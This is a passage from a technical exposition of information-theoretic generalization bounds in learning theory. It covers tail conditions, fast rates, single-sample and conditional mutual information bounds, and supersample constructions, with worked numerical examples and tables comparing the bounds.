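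A sub-gamma variable has a somewhat heavier tail than a normal one. Its cumulant-generating function is at most ψ(t) = σ²t²/(2(1 − ct)) for t below 1/c. To find the inverse conjugate, split y/t into cy + y(1 − ct)/t, so that

(y + ψ(t))/t = cy + y(1 − ct)/t + σ²t/(2(1 − ct)).

The last two terms have the product σ²y/2, which does not depend on t, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives ψ*⁻¹(y) = √(2σ²y) + cy, and hence

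expected gap ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/n) + cI(S;W)/n.

The extra term is small when the information per example is small. Sub-exponential losses, for which the quadratic bound holds only for t below some limit 1/α, behave similarly. The square-root bound holds until the information per example reaches σ²/(2α²), and beyond that the bound grows linearly. So heavier tails of this kind matter mainly for algorithms that store a lot of information about each example.

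### Only the lower tail matters

An algorithm overfits by choosing a hypothesis whose training loss is low by chance. An upper bound on the gap therefore depends on how far the loss can fall below its mean, which is why K_w contains −ℓ. The upper tail matters only for the opposite error, a training loss that is too high.

Let each example be a list of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers. Each hypothesis corresponds to one position in the list, and its loss is the square of the number there, so every hypothesis has an expected risk of 1. The loss's lower tail is sub-Gaussian with σ² = 2, while its upper tail is only sub-gamma, with σ² = 2 and c = 2. Suppose there are 100 examples and the algorithm picks the position with the smallest average loss. Then I(S;W) = log 1000, and the average gap is about 0.40, compared with a bound of 0.53. If the algorithm instead picks the position with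 the largest average loss, the training loss exceeds the expected risk by about 0.52 on average, compared with a bound of 0.66.

Using the wrong tail can produce a false bound. Suppose a loss is 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, independently for each of 1,000 hypotheses, and the algorithm sees one example. The algorithm will almost certainly find a hypothesis with a training loss of 0, so the gap is about 0.99. The upper tail of this loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.1, but with that value the bound would limit the gap to 0.37. Banerjee and Montúfar define sub-gamma losses by their upper tail, but their proof takes the exponential moment of −ℓ, so their bound needs the condition on the lower tail.

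For a non-negative loss, the lower tail takes care of itself. Since exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0,

E exp(−tℓ(w,Z)) ≤ 1 − tL_μ(w) + t²E ℓ(w,Z)²/2 ≤ exp(−tL_μ(w) + t²m/2),

where m is an upper limit on the second moment E ℓ(w,Z)² for all w. This makes K_w(t) at most mt²/2, and so

expected gap ≤ √(2m I(S;W)/n).

The loss itself does not need to have any exponential moments. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a finite second moment is enough for their one-sided condition. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) also replaces the sub-Gaussian parameter with second moments.

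The gain can be large even for bounded losses. The second moment of a 0–1 loss is its error probability, so if every hypothesis errs at most 1% of the time, √m = 0.1 replaces Hoeffding's 0.5. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the bound then falls from 0.019 to 0.0037.

A log-normal loss, the exponential of a normal variable, shows how weak the condition is. All its moments are finite, but E exp(tℓ) is infinite for every positive t. If the normal variable is standard, m = e² ≈ 7.4, and the bound in the same example is 0.10.

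The drawback is that the bound depends on m, the raw second moment, rather than the variance. Adding 10 to every loss changes neither the gap nor the variance, but it raises m to 140 and the bound to 0.44. If the minimum loss is known, subtracting it from every loss first avoids this increase.

The one-sided argument doesn't help when an algorithm selects for large values, as when it maximises a reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) states that the standard exponential-moment methods do not work for heavy-tailed sub-Weibull variables, whose tails decay more slowly than an exponential. These cases need other tools, such as divergences other than KL.

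### Fast rates

With a fixed amount of information, the bounds so far shrink as 1/√n, while many learning problems have gaps that shrink as 1/n. Zero training error is the simplest case in which an information bound achieves the faster rate. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, convexity gives exp(−tℓ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−t))ℓ, and therefore

E exp(−tℓ(w,Z)) ≤ exp(−(1 − e^(−t))L_μ(w)).

Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to n(1 − e^(−t))L_μ(w) − ntL_s(w) then yields

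E L_μ(W) ≤ (t E L_S(W) + I(S;W)/n)/(1 − e^(−t)).

If the training error is always zero, letting t grow gives E L_μ(W) ≤ I(S;W)/n. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.0007 instead of 0.019. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues derive an equivalent inequality from a bound by Catoni.

When the training error is not close to zero, its coefficient t/(1 − e^(−t)) makes the bound loose. The coefficient is 1.58 at t = 1, so the bound on the gap includes 0.58 times the training error, however large n is. Reducing t shrinks this term but increases the information term, and choosing t to balance the two gives a bound with a square root again.

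The remedy is to measure losses relative to the best hypothesis w*, the one with the smallest expected risk. The excess loss is r(w,z) = ℓ(w,z) − ℓ(w*,z). Its expected value is the excess risk, and its average on the training sample is the empirical excess risk. Replacing ℓ with r leaves the expected gap unchanged, because w* does not depend on the sample.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds*, introduced a condition on r that yields a fast rate, and they developed it further in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023). Their (η,c)-central condition requires that, for some η > 0 and some c between 0 and 1,

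log E exp(−ηr(W̄,Z̄)) ≤ −cη E r(W̄,Z̄),

with a positive mean on the right. Jensen's inequality says that the left-hand side is never below −ηE r(W̄,Z̄), so c measures how nearly the exponential moment attains that minimum. The condition means, roughly, that r fluctuates little when its mean is small. If r is bounded below, for instance, it is enough that the second moment of r is at most a constant times its mean.

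The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the output and one example, with the function −ηr:

I(W;Z_i) ≥ −η E r(W,Z_i) − log E exp(−ηr(W̄,Z̄)) ≥ −η E r(W,Z_i) + cη E r(W̄,Z̄).

Averaging over i and dividing by cη bounds the expected excess risk. Subtracting the empirical excess risk then gives

expected gap ≤ ((1 − c)/c) · E[empirical excess risk] + (1/(cηn)) Σ I(W;Z_i).

The sum is at most I(S;W), so the last term is at most I(S;W)/(cηn). The first term is zero or negative for an algorithm that minimises the empirical risk, since the algorithm's output has a training loss no higher than that of w*. The square root disappears because η stays fixed. In the sub-Gaussian proof, t had to shrink with the information to keep the variance term small. Here the corresponding term is a multiple of the excess risk, so the proof moves it to the other side of the inequality.

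Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal variable with variance 1 by the sample average W, using squared-error loss. The condition holds with η = 1/8 and c = 1/2. I(S;W) is infinite, but I(W;Z_i) = ½ log(n/(n − 1)), or about 1/(2n). Since the empirical excess risk averages −1/n, the bound is about 7/n, while the expected gap is 2/n. The table compares this bound with square-root bounds that use the lower tail of the loss and that of the excess loss.

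| n | True gap | Square root, loss | Square root, excess loss | Central condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.0028 | 0.0070 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.00028 | 0.00070 |

The square-root bound for the excess loss is also fast, and here it is the tightest of the three. As W approaches the true mean, its loss on a new example approaches that of w*, so the standard deviation of r shrinks as 1/√n, while that of ℓ does not. The central condition has the advantage that its constants need not change with n. Wu and colleagues checked this in a simulated two-dimensional logistic regression with 50 to 500 examples. With η fixed at 0.8, they estimated c at about 0.385 for every sample size. This check requires knowing w* and drawing many samples, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

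The condition fails when several hypotheses are equally good. Suppose Z is standard normal, the only hypotheses are +1 and −1, the loss is squared error, and the algorithm returns the hypothesis with the smaller training loss. Both hypotheses have an expected risk of 2, so the mean of r is zero, yet log E exp(−ηr) = log(½ + ½exp(8η²)) is positive for every η > 0. The true gap is √(8/(πn)), or 0.16 for n = 100. Since I(S;W) is log 2 for every n, a bound proportional to I(S;W)/n would shrink faster than the gap and fail for large n. Wu and colleagues consider exact ties rare but suggest that they may be relevant to deep learning, where training can often end at many different solutions with very low excess risk.

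Near-ties satisfy the condition but make the constants large. If the mean of Z is ε > 0 instead of zero, hypothesis +1 is better by 4ε, and the condition holds only for η below ε/2. The factor 1/(cη) in the bound is then at least 8/ε, which is 800 for ε = 0.01.

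## Measuring the information about one training example at a time

The bound based on I(S;W) is infinite for an algorithm as harmless as averaging n normal measurements. The single-sample bound of Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, introduced above, avoids this by splitting the gap into n terms before decoupling anything. By definition,

expected gap = (1/n) Σ E[L_μ(W) − ℓ(W,Z_i)],

and the i-th term depends only on the joint law of W and Z_i. That term is itself an expected gap. It belongs to an algorithm that receives the single example Z_i and treats the other n − 1 examples as internal randomness. The whole-sample theorem with n = 1 limits the size of the term to √(2σ²I(W;Z_i)), and averaging over i gives

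|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ²I(W;Z_i)).

### Why the bound is never larger

Write Z_{<i} for the examples before the i-th. The examples are independent, so I(Z_i;Z_{<i}) = 0, and using the chain rule twice gives

I(Z_i;W|Z_{<i}) = I(Z_i;W,Z_{<i}) = I(Z_i;W) + I(Z_i;Z_{<i}|W) ≥ I(Z_i;W).

The left-hand sides add up to I(S;W), so the single-sample terms add up to at most I(S;W). Since an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average,

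(1/n) Σ √(2σ²I(W;Z_i)) ≤ √((2σ²/n) Σ I(W;Z_i)) ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/n).

The proof discards I(Z_i;Z_{<i}|W), which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe as an artificial dependence between examples. If two numbers are independent, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other, but if we also know their average, we can calculate the other exactly. I(S;W) includes this dependence, although it has no effect on the expected gap.

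Suppose the training data are 100 tosses of a fair coin, the algorithm returns the proportion of heads, and the loss is squared error. I(S;W) is then the entropy of the number of heads, 3.03 nats, which gives a whole-sample bound of 0.123. I(W;Z_i) is 0.005 nats, which gives a single-sample bound of 0.050. The true generalisation gap is 0.005.

The first inequality in the last display is also very loose when the output depends heavily on a few examples and not on the rest. For example, an algorithm might receive 1,000 fixed inputs with coin-toss labels, store the first 100 labels and predict 0 for the other inputs. Its generalisation gap, measured on fresh labels for the same inputs, is 0.05. The single-sample bound is 0.059, because it averages 100 terms equal to √(log 2 / 2) and 900 terms equal to zero. The whole-sample bound is 0.186. If the algorithm stores all 1,000 labels, the two bounds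 are equal.

### The mean of normal data

The earlier example of estimating a normal mean by the sample mean W, with variance 1 and squared-error loss, comes from the same paper. The expected loss is 1 + 1/n on a fresh example and 1 − 1/n on a training example, so the gap is 2/n, or 0.02 for n = 100.

I(S;W) is infinite, but I(W;Z_i) = ½ log(n/(n − 1)) is only 0.00503 nats for n = 100. The formula follows from the correlation between W and Z_i, which is 1/√n, since jointly normal variables with correlation ρ have mutual information −½ log(1 − ρ²). No single σ works for squared loss at every fixed w, so Bu, Zou and Veeravalli use the cumulant form of the bound, with W̄ and Z̄ independent. The lower tail of (W̄ − Z̄)² is sub-Gaussian with σ² = 2(1 + 1/n)², and the bound is

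(1 + 1/n) √(2 log(n/(n − 1))) ≈ 0.143.

This is finite but seven times the true gap, and the ratio grows with n because the bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

The square root does not make the bound shrink more slowly than the gap when the gap shrinks as 1/√n. In another of their examples, the data are points in the plane with independent standard normal coordinates. The algorithm returns the direction of the sample mean, and the loss is minus the component of a point along that direction. For n = 100, the true gap, √(π/(2n)), is 0.125, and the single-sample bound is 0.126. If the algorithm returns this direction only 5% of the time and a random one otherwise, the gap and the bound both become about 20 times smaller, but I(S;W) is still infinite.

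Single-sample information can also be infinite. The earlier threshold learner returns the smallest training input labelled 1, so W equals Z_i's input with probability about 1/n. Under the product law, that equality has probability zero, so I(W;Z_i) = ∞.

| What the algorithm returns | True gap | Single-sample bound | Whole-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of heads in 100 tosses | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.123 |
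| First 100 of 1,000 labels | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.186 |
| Mean of 100 normal examples | 0.02 | 0.143 | ∞ |
| Direction of the mean of 100 points | 0.125 | 0.126 | ∞ |
| Threshold from 10,000 inputs | 0.0001 | ∞ | ∞ |

### Recovering the exact gap

In the normal-mean example, I(W;Z_i) is about 1/(2n), which shrinks at the same rate as the generalisation gap. Wu and colleagues show that the mutual information also bounds the gap from below here, up to a constant factor. The upper bound shrinks too slowly because σ stays near √2 however large n is.

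To see why, take the true mean to be zero and expand the loss on a training example as W² − 2WZ_i + Z_i². The gap comes entirely from the middle term, since 2E[WZ_i] = 2/n. Most of the loss's fluctuation comes from Z_i², and this fluctuation makes the bound larger even though the average of Z_i² is the same whether or not W depends on Z_i.

Zhou, Tian and Liu (2023), in *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem*, remove it by applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to

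F_i = L_μ(W) − ℓ(W,Z_i) = 1 − Z_i² + 2Z_iW

with Z_i held fixed, so that only W varies. The part 1 − Z_i² is then a constant, and it averages to zero over Z_i. What remains is 2Z_iW, whose variance is 4Z_i²/n when W is independent of Z_i. The variance now shrinks along with the information. Averaging over Z_i gives

expected gap ≤ inf_λ (I(W;Z_i) + 2λ²/n)/λ = (2/n) √(n log(n/(n − 1))),

which is 0.02005 for n = 100. (The published formula has n − 1 in place of the n under the root. That would put the bound at 0.01995, below the true gap.)

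The remaining excess disappears if a different law replaces P_W as the reference. Zhou and colleagues choose a normal law Q with the true mean and variance (n − 1)/n², which is the variance W still has once Z_i is known. Then

- D(P(W|Z_i)‖Q) = Z_i²/(2(n − 1));
- the cumulant-generating function of F_i under Q is 2λ²Z_i²(n − 1)/n².

At λ = n/(2(n − 1)), dividing each of these by λ gives Z_i²/n. The sum of the results has mean 2/n, which is exactly the gap. The bound is exact because F_i and the log density ratio are both linear in W once Z_i is fixed, which meets the earlier condition for equality in the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

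*f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error* (2022) also obtains 2/n, by finding the largest possible gap for a given amount of information and a given variance of W. For normal Z_i, the squared correlation with any W is at most 1 − exp(−2I(W;Z_i)), which is 1/n here. Since W has variance 1/n, its covariance with Z_i is at most 1/n. The gap is twice the covariance, so it is at most 2/n.

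The bound may not be exact in higher dimensions. For d-dimensional normal data with covariance matrix Σ, the true gap is 2 tr(Σ)/n, but Zhou and colleagues get a bound of (2/n)√(d tr(Σ²)) when they extend their method directly. If one of 100 coordinates has variance 1 and the others have almost none, this bound is ten times too large. Splitting the loss into coordinates and bounding each separately makes the result exact again, but few losses can be split this way.

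### Leaving out a random subset

I(W;Z_i) depends on the unknown μ, but it is easier to estimate than I(S;W) because the number of variables does not grow with n. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli estimated it for logistic regression with two features, and their estimate of the bound fell with n much as the true gap did. But they needed 5,000 training runs on independent samples, and someone with that much data would normally train on all of it.

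Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, use part of the sample to predict what the algorithm will do with all of it. Choose k of the n examples at random. Call them S_J and the others S_{−J}. The average loss on a random subset is an unbiased estimate of the training loss, so the expected gap equals the expected value of L_μ(W) − L_{S_J}(W). With S_{−J} fixed, the k examples in S_J are still independent draws from μ, and the earlier proof gives

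expected gap ≤ E √((2σ²/k) E[D(P(W|S)‖Q) | S_{−J}]).

Here Q can be any law on hypotheses that is calculated without S_J. It serves as a forecast of the output law, and the bound is small if adding the k missing examples changes the output law very little. The forecast can also depend on the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which it reads the examples.

For a loss between a and b and k = 1, there is a sharper version:

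expected gap ≤ ((b − a)/√2) E √D(P(W|S)‖Q).

All the averaging now happens outside the square root. If the forecast is perfect 99% of the time and the divergence is 1 nat otherwise, the average of the root is 0.01, but the root of the average is 0.1. In *On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues (2020) derive the single-sample bound and the first random-subset bound from a common lemma. They point out that the lemma cannot yield the sharper version, because it keeps the average over the omitted example inside the root. The sharper version also does not extend to all sub-Gaussian losses, because the usual assumption concerns how the loss varies with the example, and here every example is fixed and only the hypothesis varies.

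Knowing the other examples can loosen the bound, because I(W;Z_i|S_{−i}) is at least I(W;Z_i) by the same chain-rule argument as before, where S_{−i} is the sample without Z_i. This conditional information is infinite for the plain sample mean, because W and the other n − 1 examples determine Z_i. Suppose the algorithm adds normal noise of variance 1/n to the mean of n = 100 examples, and the forecast is the mean of the other 99 plus noise of the same variance. The divergence averages 0.0051 nats, compared with 0.0025 for I(W;Z_i) and 0.0035 for I(S;W)/n. The random-subset bound is the loosest of the three here, but its divergence can be computed from the data. Negrea and colleagues designed it for Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, and found that leaving out one example at a time worked best there.

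### Dependence that involves several examples at once

The earlier example of two fair bits extends to any larger number of bits. If W records whether the number of ones is odd, it is independent of each bit on its own, but all the bits together determine it. Every I(W;Z_i) is zero, so the expected gap is zero for any bounded loss, although the gap on a particular sample can still be large.

The earlier algorithm that sometimes reverses its stored labels is an example. It receives an odd number of fixed inputs with coin-toss labels. It stores the labels unchanged if the number of ones is even and reverses them all if it is odd. Any stored list could have come from exactly two equally likely label sequences, the list itself and the list with every label reversed. Given the stored list, each label is therefore still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(W;Z_i) is zero for every i. But the gap is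 always +1/2 or −1/2, so its square is always 1/4.

Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, prove the same limitation for i.i.d. examples. Each example is a random bit string, and a hypothesis is a division of all possible strings into groups of n. The algorithm returns a random division W in which the training set forms one of the groups. The loss on a string is 1 if its group contains an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise. All the training examples therefore have the same loss, while about half of the other groups have loss 1. For long strings, the expected risk is close to 1/2, but the training loss is 0 or 1. By symmetry, W is independent of each individual example.

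Therefore, no bound built from single-sample terms can control the expected squared gap or guarantee a small gap with high probability. Replacing KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance doesn't help, because the distribution of W given Z_i is identical to the distribution of W, so every distance between them is zero.

Pairs of examples are enough to detect the problem. The squared gap is an average of n² products,

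(ℓ(W,Z_i) − L_μ(W))(ℓ(W,Z_j) − L_μ(W)).

For losses between 0 and 1, the n products with i = j contribute at most 1/n. When i and j differ, the product would average zero if W were independent of the pair. It lies between −1 and 1, so the decoupling lemma with parameter 1 applies, and Harutyunyan and colleagues obtain

E (gap)² ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠j} √(2I(W;Z_i,Z_j)).

For the label-reversing algorithm, W reveals whether the two labels in any given pair agree, so W and each pair share log 2 nats of information. The bound then exceeds 1 and is vacuous, but it no longer implies a small gap.

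The pair bound is also loose when the dependence is weak. For the proportion of heads in 100 tosses, it limits the root-mean-square gap to 0.39, whereas the whole-sample bound limits the average absolute gap to 0.14. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave finding a sharper pair bound as an open problem. They also observe that training loss rarely exceeds expected risk in practice. If it never does, the gap is never negative, so the single-sample bound also limits the average absolute gap.

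## Information about which examples were used for training

For the threshold learner, which returns the smallest training input labelled 1, both I(S;W) and I(W;Z_i) are infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid this in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* by treating a list of candidate examples as known in advance. The output can then reveal only which candidates the algorithm trained on, and this information is at most one bit per training example.

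### The supersample

The construction has three steps:

1. Draw 2n independent examples from μ and arrange them in n pairs (Z_{i,0}, Z_{i,1}). Together they form the supersample Z̃.
2. Toss n fair coins U = (U_1, …, U_n), independently of Z̃. Coin i selects Z_{i,U_i} for training and holds out the other member of the pair.
3. Run the algorithm on the n selected examples to get W.

The conditional mutual information (CMI) is I(W;U|Z̃). The selected examples are n independent draws from μ, so W has the same distribution as in ordinary training, and the held-out examples are used only in the analysis.

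Suppose the threshold learner faces the pairs (0.62, 0.31), (0.55, 0.87) and (0.12, 0.74). Inputs of at least 1/2 have label 1. The coins can fall in eight ways:

| U_1, U_2, U_3 | Training inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.62, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.62, 0.55, 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.62, 0.87, 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.62, 0.87, 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.31, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.55 |
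| 1, 0, 1 | 0.31, 0.55, 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0.87, 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.31, 0.87, 0.74 | 0.74 |

Someone who knows the pairs and sees the output 0.62 can infer that U_1 = 0 and U_2 = 1, but learns nothing about U_3. The four outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Since the algorithm is deterministic, the information for this supersample is the entropy of the output, 1.75 log 2 ≈ 1.21 nats. CMI is the average of this information over supersamples. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that, because the probabilities halve in this way, the learner's CMI is below 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 nats for any number of examples.

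For any algorithm, CMI is at most the entropy of the coins, n log 2. It is also at most I(S;W), as Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, prove with the chain rule. The output depends on Z̃ and U only through the training sample, so I(W;Z̃,U) = I(S;W), and therefore

I(S;W) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;U|Z̃).

The first term on the right is the information the output contains about the candidates themselves. This term is infinite for the threshold learner, and CMI leaves it out.

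### From the coins to the gap

Assume losses between 0 and 1, and let ΔL_i = ℓ(W,Z_{i,1}) − ℓ(W,Z_{i,0}). On pair i, the held-out loss minus the training loss is ΔL_i if U_i = 0 and −ΔL_i if U_i = 1. The held-out examples are independent of W, so their average loss has mean E L_μ(W), and

expected gap = E (1/n) Σ (−1)^{U_i} ΔL_i.

Now fix the supersample and apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The reference law replaces U with fresh coins U′ that are independent of W. For a fixed hypothesis, ΔL_i is a fixed number δ_i between −1 and 1, and the fresh coin gives it a random sign, so

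E exp(λ(−1)^{U′_i} δ_i/n) = cosh(λδ_i/n) ≤ exp(λ²/(2n²)).

The product of the n factors is at most exp(λ²/(2n)). For λ > 0, the average gap for this supersample is therefore at most I(W;U|Z̃ = z̃)/λ + λ/(2n). Averaging over supersamples turns the information into CMI, and optimising over λ as before gives

|expected gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

The square-root bound is 0.14 at 0.01 nats per pair and reaches 1 at half a nat per pair, so it is non-vacuous only when CMI is below n/2. At the maximum of log 2 nats per pair, it is 1.18. Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that their bounds become non-vacuous as soon as CMI falls below n log 2, which is true of their bound for zero training error, described below, but not of the square-root bound. For the threshold learner with 10,000 examples, the square-root bound is 0.017.

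CMI is never larger than I(S;W), but the CMI bound can be larger than the earlier bound based on I(S;W). For losses between 0 and 1, the earlier bound was √(I(S;W)/(2n)), so the CMI bound is smaller only if CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W). For a choice among 1,000 hypotheses with 10,000 examples, both quantities are at most log 1000, which gives bounds of 0.037 with CMI and 0.019 with I(S;W). The constant in the CMI bound is twice as large because a difference of two losses ranges from −1 to 1. Haghifam and colleagues also consider more than two candidates for each training position. When the set of hypotheses is finite, CMI approaches I(S;W) as the number of candidates grows, and a refined version of the bound then recovers the smaller constant.

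Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound can also apply to unbounded losses. If ℓ(w,z) and ℓ(w,z′) differ by at most Δ(z,z′) for every w, the bound is √(2 CMI · E Δ(Z,Z′)²/n), where Z and Z′ are independent draws from μ. Suppose an algorithm returns the median of 1,001 normal measurements with variance 1, and the loss is the absolute error |w − z|. The median is one of 2,002 candidates, so CMI is at most log 2002 ≈ 7.6 nats, although I(S;W) is infinite. Two absolute errors differ by at most |z − z′|, whose mean square is 2, so the bound is 0.17, while the true gap is about 0.001.

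### One pair at a time

The gap is an average over pairs, so each pair can have its own bound, as each training example did before. Haghifam and colleagues apply the argument to one coin at a time and get

expected gap ≤ (1/n) Σ E √(2 I(W;U_i|Z̃ = z̃)),

where the expectation is over supersamples. If a lookup table stores 100 of 1,000 examples with coin-toss labels, its CMI is 100 log 2 ≈ 69 nats. The bound from the total is 0.37, and the bound from individual coins is 0.12, compared with a true gap of 0.05.

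Conditioning on less of the supersample reduces the information further. The chain-rule argument that gave I(W;Z_i) ≤ I(W;Z_i|S_{−i}) applies again because U_i is independent of the supersample. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds that condition only on pair i, or on just one of its members. One member is enough because swapping the members of a pair and reversing its coin leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Both losses therefore contribute equally to E (−1)^{U_i}ΔL_i, so this expectation is twice the contribution of ℓ(W,Z_{i,1}) alone.

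The table compares these bounds when the learner outputs the average of 100 fair coin tosses and the loss is squared error, where the true gap is 0.005. In each row, the square root comes after all the averaging over examples.

| Information measured | Nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, I(S;W) | 3.03 | 0.12 |
| All coins, given the supersample (CMI) | 2.68 | 0.23 |
| Single example, I(W;Z_i) | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
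| One coin, given the supersample | 0.0051 | 0.10 |
| One coin, given its own pair | 0.0025 | 0.071 |
| One coin, given one member of its pair | 0.0013 | 0.050 |

The output's information about the coin, given the coin's own pair, is half the single-example information, but this doesn't offset the larger constant. Taking the square root separately for each possible pair before averaging lowers the bound from 0.071 to 0.050, because the output reveals nothing about the coin in the half of pairs whose two tosses are equal.

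### Predictions, losses and loss differences

The proof uses W only to calculate ΔL_i, so it still works if ΔL_i itself takes the place of W as the output. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, use this to show that

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2 I(ΔL_i;U_i|Z̃)).

Once the supersample is known, the parameters determine the predictions on pair i, the predictions determine the two losses, and the losses determine ΔL_i. By the data processing inequality, the information about U_i cannot increase at any of these steps:

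I(ΔL_i;U_i|Z̃) ≤ I(losses;U_i|Z̃) ≤ I(predictions;U_i|Z̃) ≤ I(W;U_i|Z̃).

Each step discards something that does not affect the gap:

- **Functional CMI** uses the predictions, and so ignores anything in the parameters that has no effect on them. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its entire training set, so its CMI is n log 2 for continuous data, but its predictions may reveal much less.
- **Evaluated CMI** uses the losses, and so ignores which wrong answer the model gave. Suppose a digit classifier misreads both members of a pair, always calling the training member a 3 and the other a 7. The predictions reveal the coin, but both 0–1 losses are 1 however it fell.
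- **Loss-difference CMI** ignores the level that the two losses share. If both losses are 0.2 when U_i = 0 and 0.6 when U_i = 1, the losses reveal the coin, but their difference is always zero.

Replacing the parameters with predictions or losses also makes the information easier to estimate. With ten classes, the predictions on a pair can take 100 values, the 0–1 losses four, and the difference between the two losses three. This matters for neural networks, whose parameters have too many dimensions for a direct estimate. However, a bound based on losses holds only for the loss function used to calculate it, while one based on W holds for every loss function with the required range.

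Wang and Mao also remove the conditioning on the supersample, because I(ΔL_i;U_i) is at most I(ΔL_i;U_i|Z̃). A lookup table that stores all n coin-toss labels and predicts 0 elsewhere shows the effect. The table reveals every U_i, so the parameter-based bound is 1.18. Given the labels, the loss difference reveals U_i unless both labels in the pair are 0, so the conditional information is ¾ log 2 and the bound is 1.02. Without the labels, a zero difference gives no information about U_i, so the information falls to ½ log 2 and the bound to 0.83. The true gap is 0.5.

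Some bounds need both losses. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

E L_μ(W) ≤ 2 E L_S(W) + 3 CMI/n.

With a training error of 0.01 and 0.001 nats per pair, this bound limits the expected risk to 0.023, and the square-root bound limits it to 0.055. Wang and Mao point out that the loss difference ΔL_i cannot replace the losses in this kind of bound, because the held-out loss minus twice the training loss cannot be computed from ΔL_i and the coin.

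Evaluated CMI can also bound the squared gap, but only if it is measured over several pairs together. For a random group of m pairs, *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (2022) gives the bound (8/m)(I + log 3) + 1/(2m), where I is the information between the group's losses and its coins. Even when I is zero, the bound exceeds 1 for groups of fewer than ten pairs. This is consistent with the earlier finding that information about single examples cannot control the squared gap.

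### Zero training error

When the training error is always zero, an algorithm is said to interpolate the data. For such algorithms, Steinke and Zakynthinou replace the square-root bound with

E L_μ(W) ≤ CMI/(n log 2),

which is below 1 whenever CMI is below its maximum. For the threshold learner with 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0002, about twice the true risk.

For 0–1 loss, Wang and Mao turn the inequality into an identity. Let r_i be the probability that the output is wrong on the held-out member of pair i. An error there makes ΔL_i either 1 or −1, and the sign reveals the coin, since the training member's loss is always zero. If there is no error, ΔL_i = 0. The probability of an error doesn't depend on how the coin fell, so a zero difference leaves the coin fair. The entropy that remains in U_i once ΔL_i is known is therefore (1 − r_i) log 2, so I(ΔL_i;U_i) = r_i log 2. Since the average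 of the r_i is the expected risk,

E L_μ(W) = Σ I(ΔL_i;U_i)/(n log 2).

For the lookup table that stores every label, each coin's information is ½ log 2, and the formula gives exactly 1/2.

The identity shows that the CMI bound is loose only because it includes information about the coins that the individual loss differences do not contain. It doesn't make risk easier to measure, because estimating I(ΔL_i;U_i) requires losses on held-out examples, and anyone who has those losses can average them to estimate the risk directly.

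Lu and colleagues extend the identity to algorithms that make training errors, provided that the order of the training examples doesn't matter. Let a be the expected training error, b the expected risk, and h(p) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Pick one member of the supersample, and let Λ be its 0–1 loss and T record whether the algorithm trained on it. If half the supersample is held out,

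I(Λ;T) = h((a + b)/2) − ½h(a) − ½h(b).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, the information is 0.0145 nats, and the square-root bound on the gap is 0.17. If a is known and b is at least a, solving the equation for b gives 0.15, and therefore the true gap of 0.10.

### Leaving out one example or several

The paired supersample doubles the number of examples, and there are 2ⁿ ways for the coins to fall. Leave-one-out CMI needs only one extra example. It uses n + 1 candidates, leaves out one at random, and measures the information between W and the index V of the omitted candidate. For losses between 0 and 1,

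expected gap ≤ ((n + 1)/n) √(½ I(W;V|Z̃)).

Only n + 1 training sets are possible, which makes the information much easier to calculate. However, the bound no longer divides the information by n, so it shrinks only if the information does. For the threshold learner, the information does shrink, because the output changes only when the omitted candidate is the smallest input labelled 1. With n = 10,000, the information is 0.0010 nats and the bound is 0.023.

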